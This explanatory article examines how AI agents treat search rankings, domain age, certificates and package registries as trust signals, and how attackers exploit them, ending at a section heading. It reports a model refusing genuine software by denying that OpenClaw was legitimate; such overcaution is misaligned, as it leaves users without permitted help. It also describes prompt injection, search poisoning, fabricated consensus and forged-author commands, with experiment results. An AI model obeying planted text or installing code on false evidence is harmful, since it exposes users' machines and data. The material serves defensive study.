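# How AI agents use search indexes, domain reputation, certificates and package registries to judge safety, and how those signals are manipulated

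## What agents consult before they act

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, running commands or sending data. Almost all the pages and programs it encounters come from unknown sources, and examining each one in full would take more effort than most tasks justify. So agents, like people, rely on trust signals, which are facts about a site or a piece of software that they take as evidence of safety. Examples include a high place in search results, an old domain name, a valid certificate and a listing in a software registry. The organizations behind these signals mostly issue them for purposes other than judging safety, and an attacker can often acquire the same signals as an honest publisher.

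### One request, four services

A developer asks a coding agent to add sign-in to a JavaScript web application. The agent has a search tool, a browser and a shell for running commands. It searches for a suitable library, opens the documentation for one of the top results over HTTPS (the encrypted form of the web's protocol), finds the install command and runs it. The command downloads the library, and any other packages it needs, from npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub operates. A package registry is a public service from which programmers install software by name. The agent builds a login form around the library's code, starts the application to test it and reports that sign-in works. The whole task may take a few minutes.

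That choice of library matters because sign-in code handles users' passwords and, on the developer's machine, normally runs with the developer's own permissions.

Four services shaped the result, though neither the developer nor the agent used any of them to check whether the library was safe. The search index determined which libraries the agent considered. The documentation was on a domain whose name looked like the project's own, and the agent may have seen that name in training or on a list of reputable sites. A certificate authority had issued the certificate that let the browser open the page without a warning. The registry matched a short name in a command to a particular set of files.

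### How each service works

The web has no central list of pages, so search engines must build their own. Google Search works in three stages. In crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones, read the lists of pages that site owners submit, and download what they find. In indexing, Google analyzes the text and images, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group, and stores the result in a large database. In serving, it matches a query against that database and returns the pages it believes are "the highest quality and most relevant to the user's query". The results can depend on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and language. Google doesn't accept payment to rank a page higher, and it doesn't guarantee that it will index any given page. Google's guide to this process doesn't mention checking whether a command printed on a page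 is safe to run.

The holder of a domain name rents it through a company called a registrar, for one to ten years at a time, according to the *Q27 Life Cycle Diagram* from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. For names under general endings such as .com, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days after it. The registrar may delete the name at any time after expiry, but must first disconnect it from its website for a period. After deletion, the former holder usually has 30 days to redeem the name. Five days later, anyone may register it. A stranger can therefore take over a name about five weeks after it expires, while old links and recommendations still point to it. A section below covers this leftover trust.

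A domain's standing covers more than its registration. Security companies score domains on age and any history of abuse, and operators keep allowlists of destinations that a system accepts without further checks. These scores and allowlist entries apply to the domain name, regardless of who currently holds it.

A certificate is a narrower signal that ties an encryption key to a domain name. A site presents one when a browser or an agent connects over HTTPS, and it is signed by a certificate authority that browsers recognize. Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues free certificates, describes the process in *How It Works*. Software on the applicant's server requests a certificate, and the authority replies with a challenge, such as placing a file at a given address on the site or, as Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* explains, putting a set value in the domain's public records. The authority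 checks the answer from several points on the network, so an attacker who has tampered with one route is less likely to fool it. It then signs the certificate and enters it in public logs. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by the service's creators, describes validation and issuance as "fully robotic".

A domain-validated certificate shows only that its applicant controlled the domain at the time of issue. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers. The forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* make the issuing authority warrant that it followed a procedure for verifying that the applicant controlled the domain or had the right to use it. Since March 2026 they have also limited certificates to 200 days. Stricter certificates also identify the legal entity behind a site, but the forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) disclaim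 any assurance that the holder is honest or "safe" to do business with.

Publishing a package takes little more than an account. The author writes the code and a short file describing it, then runs one command, using either two-factor login or a special access token, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. The package is then public under the chosen name. Maintainers can opt for staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it, but the approver is one of the project's own maintainers. Some package names start with the user or organization they belong to, while others have no prefix and share one namespace, according to npm's *About public packages*. npm advises authors not to pick names spelled like existing ones. It does not search the registry for names held by squatters, so a package can hold a name without npm considering its claim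 to that name valid, according to npm's *Dispute Resolution*.

| Signal | Who issues it | What it literally attests | What an agent may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rank | The search engine | Its ranking system judged the page a good match for this query | The page is official, accurate or safe to follow |
| Domain registration and age | Registrars and the operators of endings such as .com | Someone holds the name, under a registration that began on a given date | The organization that the name suggests runs the site, and always has |
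| Domain reputation | Security companies and keepers of allowlists | Past observations of the name gave little cause for alarm | The page now on that domain is harmless |
| Domain-validated certificate | A certificate authority | The applicant controlled the domain at the time of issue | The site's operator is honest, or is the company it appears to be |
| Registry listing | The registry, at the publisher's request | An account holder published these files under this name | Someone vetted the code, or this is the package the user meant |

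### Trust oracles and trust boundaries

Everything in the table's third column can be true of a malicious library with a well-made website. An agent mistakenly moves from the third column to the fourth whenever it treats one of these services as a trust oracle, meaning an outside service whose answer it accepts as settling whether something is safe. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) uses "oracle" in a related sense, for knowledge stores whose answers agents accept without checking. Whether a service is a trust oracle depends on how the agent uses it. One agent may use a search index to find candidates to examine, while a less careful agent may take the same results as proof of safety.

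*SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents' permissions fit the trust their inputs deserve, argues that agents need to weight each source by its reputation because fixed allowlists cannot keep up with the number of tools available. A single store of agent tools already listed more than 34,000 third-party endpoints. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also finds lists of trusted sites inadequate, because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere and a check on the first domain can miss the real destination. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent crawler with no access to users' conversations has already seen the exact address in public. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain a user's private data, and the agent may open it without asking the user.

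A search index is suited to this check because the check only concerns whether the address itself could leak data. OpenAI states that a match does not make the page's content trustworthy. A reputation score could likewise serve as one input among several, but an agent treats it as proof of safety if a good score is enough to get a package installed.

Such a decision belongs at a trust boundary, the point where someone or something must check data or a request before it can cause an action. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this boundary as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Data must be validated before it crosses. MITRE lists mixing the two kinds of data in one structure as a weakness, but a language model's working text routinely combines the developer's request and a stranger's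 web page in the same stream of words.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) counts seven boundaries in open agent systems, and the sign-in job crosses several of them. Outside content enters the agent's context when it opens the documentation, and the agent's plan takes effect when the install command reaches the shell. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives the question to ask at that second crossing: "Is this operand safe to pass to the executor?" The operand here is the package name, whereas the earlier certificate check, made when the connection opened, dealt with who controlled a domain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before anything runs. By that standard, the agent's own confidence in the library does not count as a check either.

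### False signals and injected instructions

Suppose an impostor runs the documentation page. The page ranks well in search, has a valid certificate, and gives an install command for a package that exists. The agent weighs this evidence as usual and installs the wrong code. Such false signals mislead an agent that is working correctly.

Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. The impostor's page might contain a passage telling AI agents to send the project's files somewhere. According to *GreyZone* (2026), the problem with such text is that it lacks the authority to issue those instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes the same distinction based on the cause of the failure. In "attribution confusion", the agent cannot tell its user's instructions from planted ones. In "judgment manipulation",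 it can tell them apart, but the data it has to read to make a decision leads it to the wrong one.

This difference affects which defenses work. One requirement in that paper is that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Installing the impostor's package arguably meets this requirement, because the developer asked for a sign-in library. Stripping commands out of web pages wouldn't help either, because the agent needs the install command to do its task.

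Researchers can test the effects of hidden orders and invented evidence separately. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) keeps the user's task and the attacker's desired recommendation fixed and varies only the manipulation. One version hides orders to the agent in a page's code, and a matching version hides invented evidence written in the third person, with no orders. Other versions forge a source's authority or plant several results that agree with one another.

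Outside the laboratory, attacks often combine poisoned search results with malicious instructions. A poisoned result can lead the agent to a page, where instructions then manipulate what it does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported. The email reads like routine correspondence about a restructuring. It includes instructions for handling an employee's details, along with false claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization and that the systems involved are approved. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss it.

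### When an agent replaces a person

These signals mislead people too, and a developer in a hurry may copy an install command from the top search result without checking it. Handing the job to an agent still changes the risk, first by shortening the time between trusting a source and acting on it. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that a single tool call can delete a filesystem or install a package with a hidden back door. Software installation used to leave especially little time, because npm ran a package's setup scripts by default as soon as the package arrived. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that from version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs scripts from a project's dependencies only with explicit approval. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm records these approvals in a file within the project.

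The change removes only one way for malicious code to run. The library's ordinary code still runs when the application starts, and in the example the agent starts the application itself minutes later to check whether sign-in works. Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to discover problems, and an agent that always installs the newest version loses that benefit. GitHub notes that attackers hope many projects will adopt a malicious release before anyone notices, and its automated update service now waits until a routine new version has been out for three days.

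Agents' errors are also more alike than those of human developers, who draw on different memories and colleagues when choosing, for example, a sign-in library. Copies of one model that send similar queries to the same index will tend to favor the same result for the same reasons. An attacker who learns how to mislead one copy can probably mislead others the same way, and can test the attack first on their own copy.

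Someone reading a web page might notice an odd spelling, or wonder why a well-known project has such a thin website. An agent's user may never see the page, and OpenAI points out that some requests, such as loading an embedded image, happen in the background. On the evidence so far, telling the agent to be suspicious is a weak substitute for a person looking at the page. *Oracle Poisoning* reports that models instructed to verify every tool response independently acknowledged the instruction in their written reasoning, then accepted the poisoned answers anyway. The models in that study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those now in use, and newer ones may do better.

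Asking the user for approval returns the decision to a person, at least formally. OpenAI warns that frequent prompts train people to click through them. A prompt can also mislead a user who reads it carefully. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested coding agents that ask before running any shell command. The attack forged the apparent author of a comment, so that an outsider's command seemed to come from a project's maintainer. The agent then explained, in the reasoning it showed the user, that the maintainer had left a fix. A user who relied on that explanation would probably approve the command, because they would have seen only the forged information that the agent saw.

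## How much a signal proves when attackers can acquire it

A trust signal is evidence of honesty only if honest sites have it more often than malicious ones do. The likelihood ratio measures the difference: it is the share of honest sites with the signal divided by the share of malicious sites with it. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the effect on a single site:

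posterior odds of honesty = prior odds of honesty × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the agent's estimate before it sees the signal, and the posterior odds are its estimate afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the site.

### Strong and weak signals

In a hypothetical example, one site in 100 is malicious, so the prior odds that a site is honest are 99 to 1. If a signal appears on 98% of honest sites and 90% of malicious ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.09. Seeing the signal raises the odds to about 108 to 1 and lowers the risk that the site is malicious only from 1% to about 0.92%. If just 5% of malicious sites have the signal, the ratio is 19.6 and the risk falls to about 0.05%. Testing the signal only on trusted sites can't distinguish these two cases, because 98% of honest sites have it in both.

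The weak signal is still useful when it is missing. Only 2% of honest sites lack it, compared with 10% of malicious ones, so its absence raises the risk that a site is malicious to about 4.8%. The risk also depends on how common malicious pages are among those the agent sees. If an attacker has steered the agent toward a set of pages in which one in five is malicious, even a page with the strong signal has about a 1.3% chance of being malicious.

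Measured ratios are scarce because someone has to establish independently which sites are malicious. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied trust seals, the badges that websites display to show that an organization has approved their practices. He compared the certifiers' membership lists with safety ratings of about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for mailings and installed downloads to see what followed. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, had approved 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones. Those counts give a ratio of about 0.45, so the seal should have made a visitor more wary. BBBOnLine's stricter seal had a ratio of about 2.4, but only three untrustworthy sites held it, and four more would have erased nearly all of its advantage.

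Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites could easily get the seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and collected fees from the sites it approved. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor penalized practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as bundling adware with downloads, so the 0.45 measures the seal against what visitors probably took it to mean. That is also the comparison that matters for an agent.

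### Signals that arrive together

An agent usually sees several signals at once, but it can multiply their ratios only if the signals occur independently among honest sites and among malicious ones. Suppose each of three signals appears on 50% of honest sites and 10% of malicious ones (the numbers are again invented), so each has a ratio of 5. If the signals are independent within each group, the combined ratio is 125, and a 1% risk falls to about 0.008%.

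Now suppose an attacker can get all three signals in one purchase by buying an established site along with its domain, ranking and reputation. If every site has either all three signals or none, the combined ratio is still 5 and the risk is about 0.2%, roughly 25 times the earlier estimate. If instead honest sites earn each signal independently while attackers buy all three together, the full set appears on 12.5% of honest sites and 10% of malicious ones. The ratio drops to 1.25, so the full set is weaker evidence than any one signal alone.

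To avoid the error, the agent has to look only at sites that already have the other signals and ask how much more often an additional signal appears on the honest ones than on the malicious ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) overlooks this question in the trust score it proposes for agent skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The score is a weighted sum of provenance, behavior, community standing and past vulnerabilities, which the paper calls "orthogonal" because each describes something different. But signals that describe different things can still come from one source. Someone who took over an established publisher's account could acquire its provenance, community standing and clean record together, and the score would credit all three. Several web pages that agree with one another pose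 the same problem if one party wrote them all, as the section on search results describes.

### Cost, and what happens when agents rely on a signal

A signal's cost is the main thing that keeps malicious sites from acquiring it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when cost has this effect, using a model of hiring. An employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

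A less productive worker skips the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which is true when the threshold *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker gets the education if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which is true when the threshold is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

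An attacker can get a free certificate or a new registry account about as easily as an honest publisher can, so by Spence's condition neither signal can separate them. In Spence's example, both groups of workers receive the same wage for the same education. An attacker, however, may gain far more from one successful deception than an honest site gains from one visitor, and can use the same purchased signal on many victims. Even a signal that costs an attacker more than it costs an honest publisher will therefore deter the attacker only if that cost exceeds what the deception brings in.

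Spence uses "signals" for characteristics that people can change at will and "indices" for those they can't. A person's age is an index because it changes, but not at the person's discretion. A domain's age is more like a signal, because someone who wants an old domain can buy one.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Spence's idea to agents that advertise their abilities to one another. An agent can easily inflate a bare accuracy figure such as 91%, but a claim that also names the test, its date and the number of samples is harder to fake because others can rerun the test.

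Honest publishers have little reason to provide such evidence if agents never look at it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) offered assistants four kinds of evidence about research software, including signed releases and provenance attestations, which are signed statements of a package's source and build process. The assistants retrieved the attestation in 2.1% of 192 trials. When all four kinds were available together, they retrieved any of them in 0.5% of trials. Most of these trials used a local model or Google's small Flash-Lite model, so stronger assistants may check more often.

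When agents rely on a signal, attackers have a reason to fake it. The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy after a change in 1971 (reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart 1984). He warned that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control (quoted in Takeda and Ueda). Economists now call this Goodhart's law.

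Goodhart later called the line a jocular footnote, but it had a serious basis. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls helping to estimate a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used this work to argue for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the measure the central bank chose was almost always the one that failed most clearly. He attributes much of the British failure to banks competing harder for deposits under the new rules, which is not deliberate deception. Relying on a trust signal undermines it more directly, since an attacker who knows that agents favor the signal has a reason to buy it.

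The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members grew over time. In January 1998, none of its 28 certified sites were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, it had 1,554 certified sites, and 3.41% were untrustworthy. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, so the trend is approximate. He argues that some users learn slowly, which lets worse sites profit from the reputation that good early members built. An AI model that learned a signal's value from old web pages would be similarly slow to recognize a decline.

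### One party posing as many

Ratings and recommendations from many people are stronger evidence only if those people are distinct. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), gave that name to one party's use of many false identities. He considered a network in which a computer knows strangers only by the messages they send. The computer could try to check that identities are distinct by requiring each to do work, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit, since one machine can do only a limited amount of work in that time. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can support 50 identities. If the computer tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources and support any number.

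Vouching does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs endorsements from, say, ten accepted identities, an attacker who gets ten accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that large open systems need a trusted authority to tie identities to distinct parties. Some rely on one implicitly. For example, a system that tells computers apart by network address depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and an unrelated change in allocation can remove the protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring one identity per party, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. Domain validation involves no such check, and one applicant can obtain certificates for many domains.

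ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains, where clients can rate them. Owners may not rate their own agents, but the rule covers only their registered addresses, so an owner can rate an agent from a new address, which costs almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains and found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

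If reviewers' first funds came from the same source, the researchers treated those reviewers as probably one party. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some of the flags may be wrong, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same place, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. Removing the flagged ratings would have left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with none.

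Xiong and colleagues also found that, on Base, the median cost of pushing an agent's average rating past a threshold of 90 was $0.0027, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments. The standard's specification warns against averaging ratings from unfiltered reviewers, but leaves the filtering to outside services that would rate the reviewers. The researchers found that no such services existed yet.

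*AgentValve* (2026) describes a way to authorize payments between agents that limits what false identities can gain, on the assumption that some will appear. Trust passes along links of limited capacity, so an attacker's identities share the capacity that honest agents have extended to them, and adding more identities does not increase the total.

### The gap between checking and using

An agent may check a signal correctly and still act on it too late. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. In the classic case, a program confirms that a file name leads to a permitted file, an attacker redirects the name, and the program opens the wrong file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name was never a stable reference to one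 file. Domain names have the same weakness, since a different owner can take one over.

Agents tend to leave a long gap between checking information and relying on it because they spend time reasoning between steps. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks in settings such as banking and travel. In 56 of them, one step read some information and a later step assumed it had not changed. These were possible openings for an attack, not successful attacks. Combining pairs of steps into single operations cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

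Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. Each agent failed on at least one type of change. In one task, the user had set a limit of $600 for a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent looked at the page but before it clicked. Agents that selected a button through the page's code, instead of by its position on the screen, often handled layout changes but still failed when prices changed. The researchers' remedy is to watch the page during planning, check for changes just before acting, and stop if there are any. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers on this kind of flaw in agents, so the evidence is still thin.

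These experiments involve gaps of seconds, but a reputation score may rest on observations that are months old. Requesting the score again just before acting doesn't help if the issuer hasn't checked the site since those observations. For code, pinning is a firmer solution. It fixes a dependency to an exact version and a content hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the files. If the files change, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. Pinning ensures that the agent installs the same code each time, but someone still has to examine that code to judge whether it is safe.

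### Four properties that agents can confuse

The calculations above treated honesty as a single property. Spence observed that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a trust signal with a high ratio for one property may have a ratio near 1 for another.

*Identity* is who is behind a site or package. A certificate is only partial evidence of it, and phishing sites have certificates too. *Continuity of ownership* means that the party who earned a name's reputation still controls the name. A name can keep its spelling, age and incoming links after someone else takes control of it. *Popularity* is the number of people who use something. It is indirect evidence of safety, because more users means more chances for someone to notice a problem, unless one party supplies the users.

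*Harmlessness* depends on what the page or code does when the agent uses it. An anonymous programmer's new library may have no history or users and still be harmless. By contrast, Direct Revenue, an advertising software company, was identifiable enough for the US Federal Trade Commission and the New York Attorney General to take it to court. It was on Edelman's list of untrustworthy TRUSTe members, though TRUSTe later said that the company had left its program. According to Edelman, its software was known to install itself without consent and to return after removal, sometimes disguised as a printer driver. Confirming who owned the company's domain, and for how long, would not have revealed this behavior.

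## Search results and the manipulation of ranking

A search engine ranks pages by relevance, and a deceptive page can be as relevant to a query as an honest one. Search poisoning means manipulating search results so that a harmful or false page appears for a chosen query. Security companies often call it SEO poisoning, after search engine optimization, the practice of getting pages to rank well. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) lists hacked sites and fraudulent ads as two other ways for malicious pages to reach the visible part of a results page.

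Some low-quality pages rank well without any attack. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of questions users ask and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms and similar low-credibility sites.

### From a query to a recommendation

An agent first turns the user's request into one or more search queries. Outsiders can guess the likely wording of these queries and write pages to match it.

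The search service then returns a ranked list, often of ten results. Each result has an address, a title and a snippet, which summarizes the page in a sentence or two. Some services also include text extracted from the page. The page's owner chooses the address and title, and can influence the snippet through a description in the page's code. The search engine decides the order, but one party can publish several of the listed pages.

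Next the agent chooses which pages to try to read in full. Paywalls and blocks on automated reading often leave it with only the search snippet. If it does get the page, it may receive text that browsers don't display to human visitors. On a forum or wiki, anyone with an account may have written part of the page. The agent may then search again before writing its answer. Outsiders don't control how it writes the answer, but they may have supplied most of the evidence it uses.

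The list may also differ from the one a person would see. Many agents get Google's results through outside services that collect them automatically. *Poisoned Google SERPs*, a study by the rank-tracking company Nozzle, reports that since September 2026 Google has often sent automated trackers normal-looking pages in which other sites, usually social sites and forums, replace the usual results. Nozzle judged 22.6% of the result pages it collected from September 13 onward to be altered, compared with 0.28% before. In *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, Montti (2026) infers that Google may be trying to deter AI scraping. Nozzle's data cover rank trackers and don't show whether the search services agents use also receive altered pages.

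### From hidden orders to false evidence

Early research on how to mislead AI search relied mainly on hidden instructions. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) called the technique a preference manipulation attack. They published pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from established brands. Hidden instructions to the model about what to recommend raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. They disclosed their results to the affected companies in March 2024.

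When several sellers could plant such text, each gained by doing so, but when they all did it, they all received fewer recommendations than if none had. Microsoft has since added protections, and the models tested are long out of date. The invented pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers named their own site in the queries.

In more recent tests, hidden instructions almost always fail, but false evidence often works. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, from June 2026, tested 13 models with a new framework called SearchGEO. Its 44 queries were split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every query once with genuine Google results and six times with manipulated ones, making 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. An attack replaced the first result, or the first three, in a list of up to ten and left the rest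 unchanged. It succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's invented product or service, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". No model recommended the invented product or service in the 572 runs with only genuine results.

| Manipulation | What the attacker supplies | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden orders | Text addressed to the agent that people can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
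| Hidden evidence | Invented findings, hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A summary that promotes the product, on a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page posing as an institutional or expert source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Fabricated consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority with a citation chain | An authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

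Across all six manipulations, the success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash followed instructions in hidden text in 2.3% of cases but adopted invented evidence in hidden text in 18.2%, although the two attacks differed only in wording. Citation chains succeeded in 65.7% of consumer-technology cases but 18.2% of finance cases.

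The more resistant models behaved differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and the researchers suspect it relied mostly on its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.90 searches per case, far more than either, yet attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time.

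These rates leave out partial influence. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved toward the attacker's claim compared with the same model's answer to the unmanipulated query. Of the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, but eight of its answers across all attack cases moved by at least that much.

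A model reviewing its own answer would probably miss much of this. In the consumer-technology cases where an attack succeeded, models gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that had no information about the attack gave the same answers an average of 0.30.

### Distinct sources and repeated ones

The researchers varied the number and position of the planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash to find out what made fabricated consensus persuasive. The success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two distinct pages that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference.

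An agent learns nothing new from a second copy of a news article, but it treats a forum thread that agrees with the article as independent confirmation. Because it assumes that different kinds of sources are independent, it counts correlated signals as if each were new evidence. Fooling it this way is easy, since one person can write both the article and the thread.

Rank within the list had no clear effect. Three consensus pages succeeded 77.3% of the time at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, and these differences could be due to chance. This is probably because the model reads the whole list, whereas a person tends to stop near the top. Ranking still determines which pages appear in the list. The test covered only one model, with about 44 cases per arrangement, so it could have missed a modest effect.

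Newer models remain vulnerable to false evidence that appears well supported. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in September 2026, using invented brands and a collection of 72,039 real web pages. It presented each false claim, unchanged, in three ways: as a bare assertion, within a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings, certifications and user reports.

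In runs where Claude Opus 4.8 encountered the claim, it endorsed the brand 29.7%, 38.6% and 51.6% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. Some other models did not show the same rise, but on average the ten models became worse at recognizing unreliable evidence as the claim's apparent support grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on SearchGEO is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic's other models would do on a different test.

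### Warnings, filters and deployment settings

The simplest defense is to tell the agent to be careful. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested this on three of the more vulnerable models, using a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice. The prompt ranked types of sources by reliability, required two or three independent sources for a claim and warned that any web content might be hostile. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

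The prompt did less against the strongest manipulations. On Gemini 3 Flash, fabricated consensus still succeeded 54.5% of the time, and the success rate of citation chains rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Requiring three independent sources offers little protection when an attacker can make that many sources look independent.

The software around a model can also raise or lower the attack success rate. The researchers ran the same three models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using its standard settings with a few changes needed for the test. The success rate fell to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 13.6% on MiniMax M2.7, but rose to 34.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. For forged authority alone, Gemini's rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. Anyone deploying an agent would need to test the model and its surrounding software together.

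In Bi and colleagues' study of why warnings fall short, a cautionary prompt raised the share of runs in which an agent obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Agents given the prompt still endorsed the brand in 38.6% of runs where the claim came with apparent support. On those claims, the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.8's endorsement rate from 51.6% to 33.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%. It also added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and made all ten models' answers somewhat less useful.

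Judging sources in a separate step may work better. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder in the prompt did little, but having another model screen the results first cut attack success by roughly half. The screening model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages, even though the researchers had not tried to disguise them. When it acted as the agent, GPT-4.1 mini was among the most easily misled models in the study. It could often recognize a bad source when that was its only task, but failed to use that ability while answering a question.

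### When the recommendation is an install command

A user has time to reconsider bad advice about a product, but a recommendation for an agent skill can be a command that installs code. SearchGEO tested this in ten OpenClaw scenarios, including travel, payroll and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario had one version with genuine search results and another in which three planted sources recommended an invented skill.

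GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers in all ten genuine cases, but in all ten attacks it accepted the invented skill and supplied the exact install command. Its 0.8% on the main test did not predict this. The researchers suspect that it resisted the attacks in that test by relying on prior knowledge, which would have helped less here because skills are new and training can't cover them all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill every time, but it gave no useful answer in any of the ten genuine cases. In eight, it denied that OpenClaw, or a way to install skills for it, was legitimate. An agent that refuses both real and invented software gets a perfect score on attack success without being able to tell them apart.

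The researchers then repeated the consensus attack on 18 cases across OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and Hermes Agent. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the inventions, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

Claude's refusals depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the skill would only read information, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a trip, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, but it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. In small checks with genuine results, it accepted Hermes Agent and ordinary developer tools as real. These samples are too small to estimate how often either error happens in practice, but they show that a test of resistance to attack also needs genuine software that the agent should accept.

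### Whether the planted page reaches the agent

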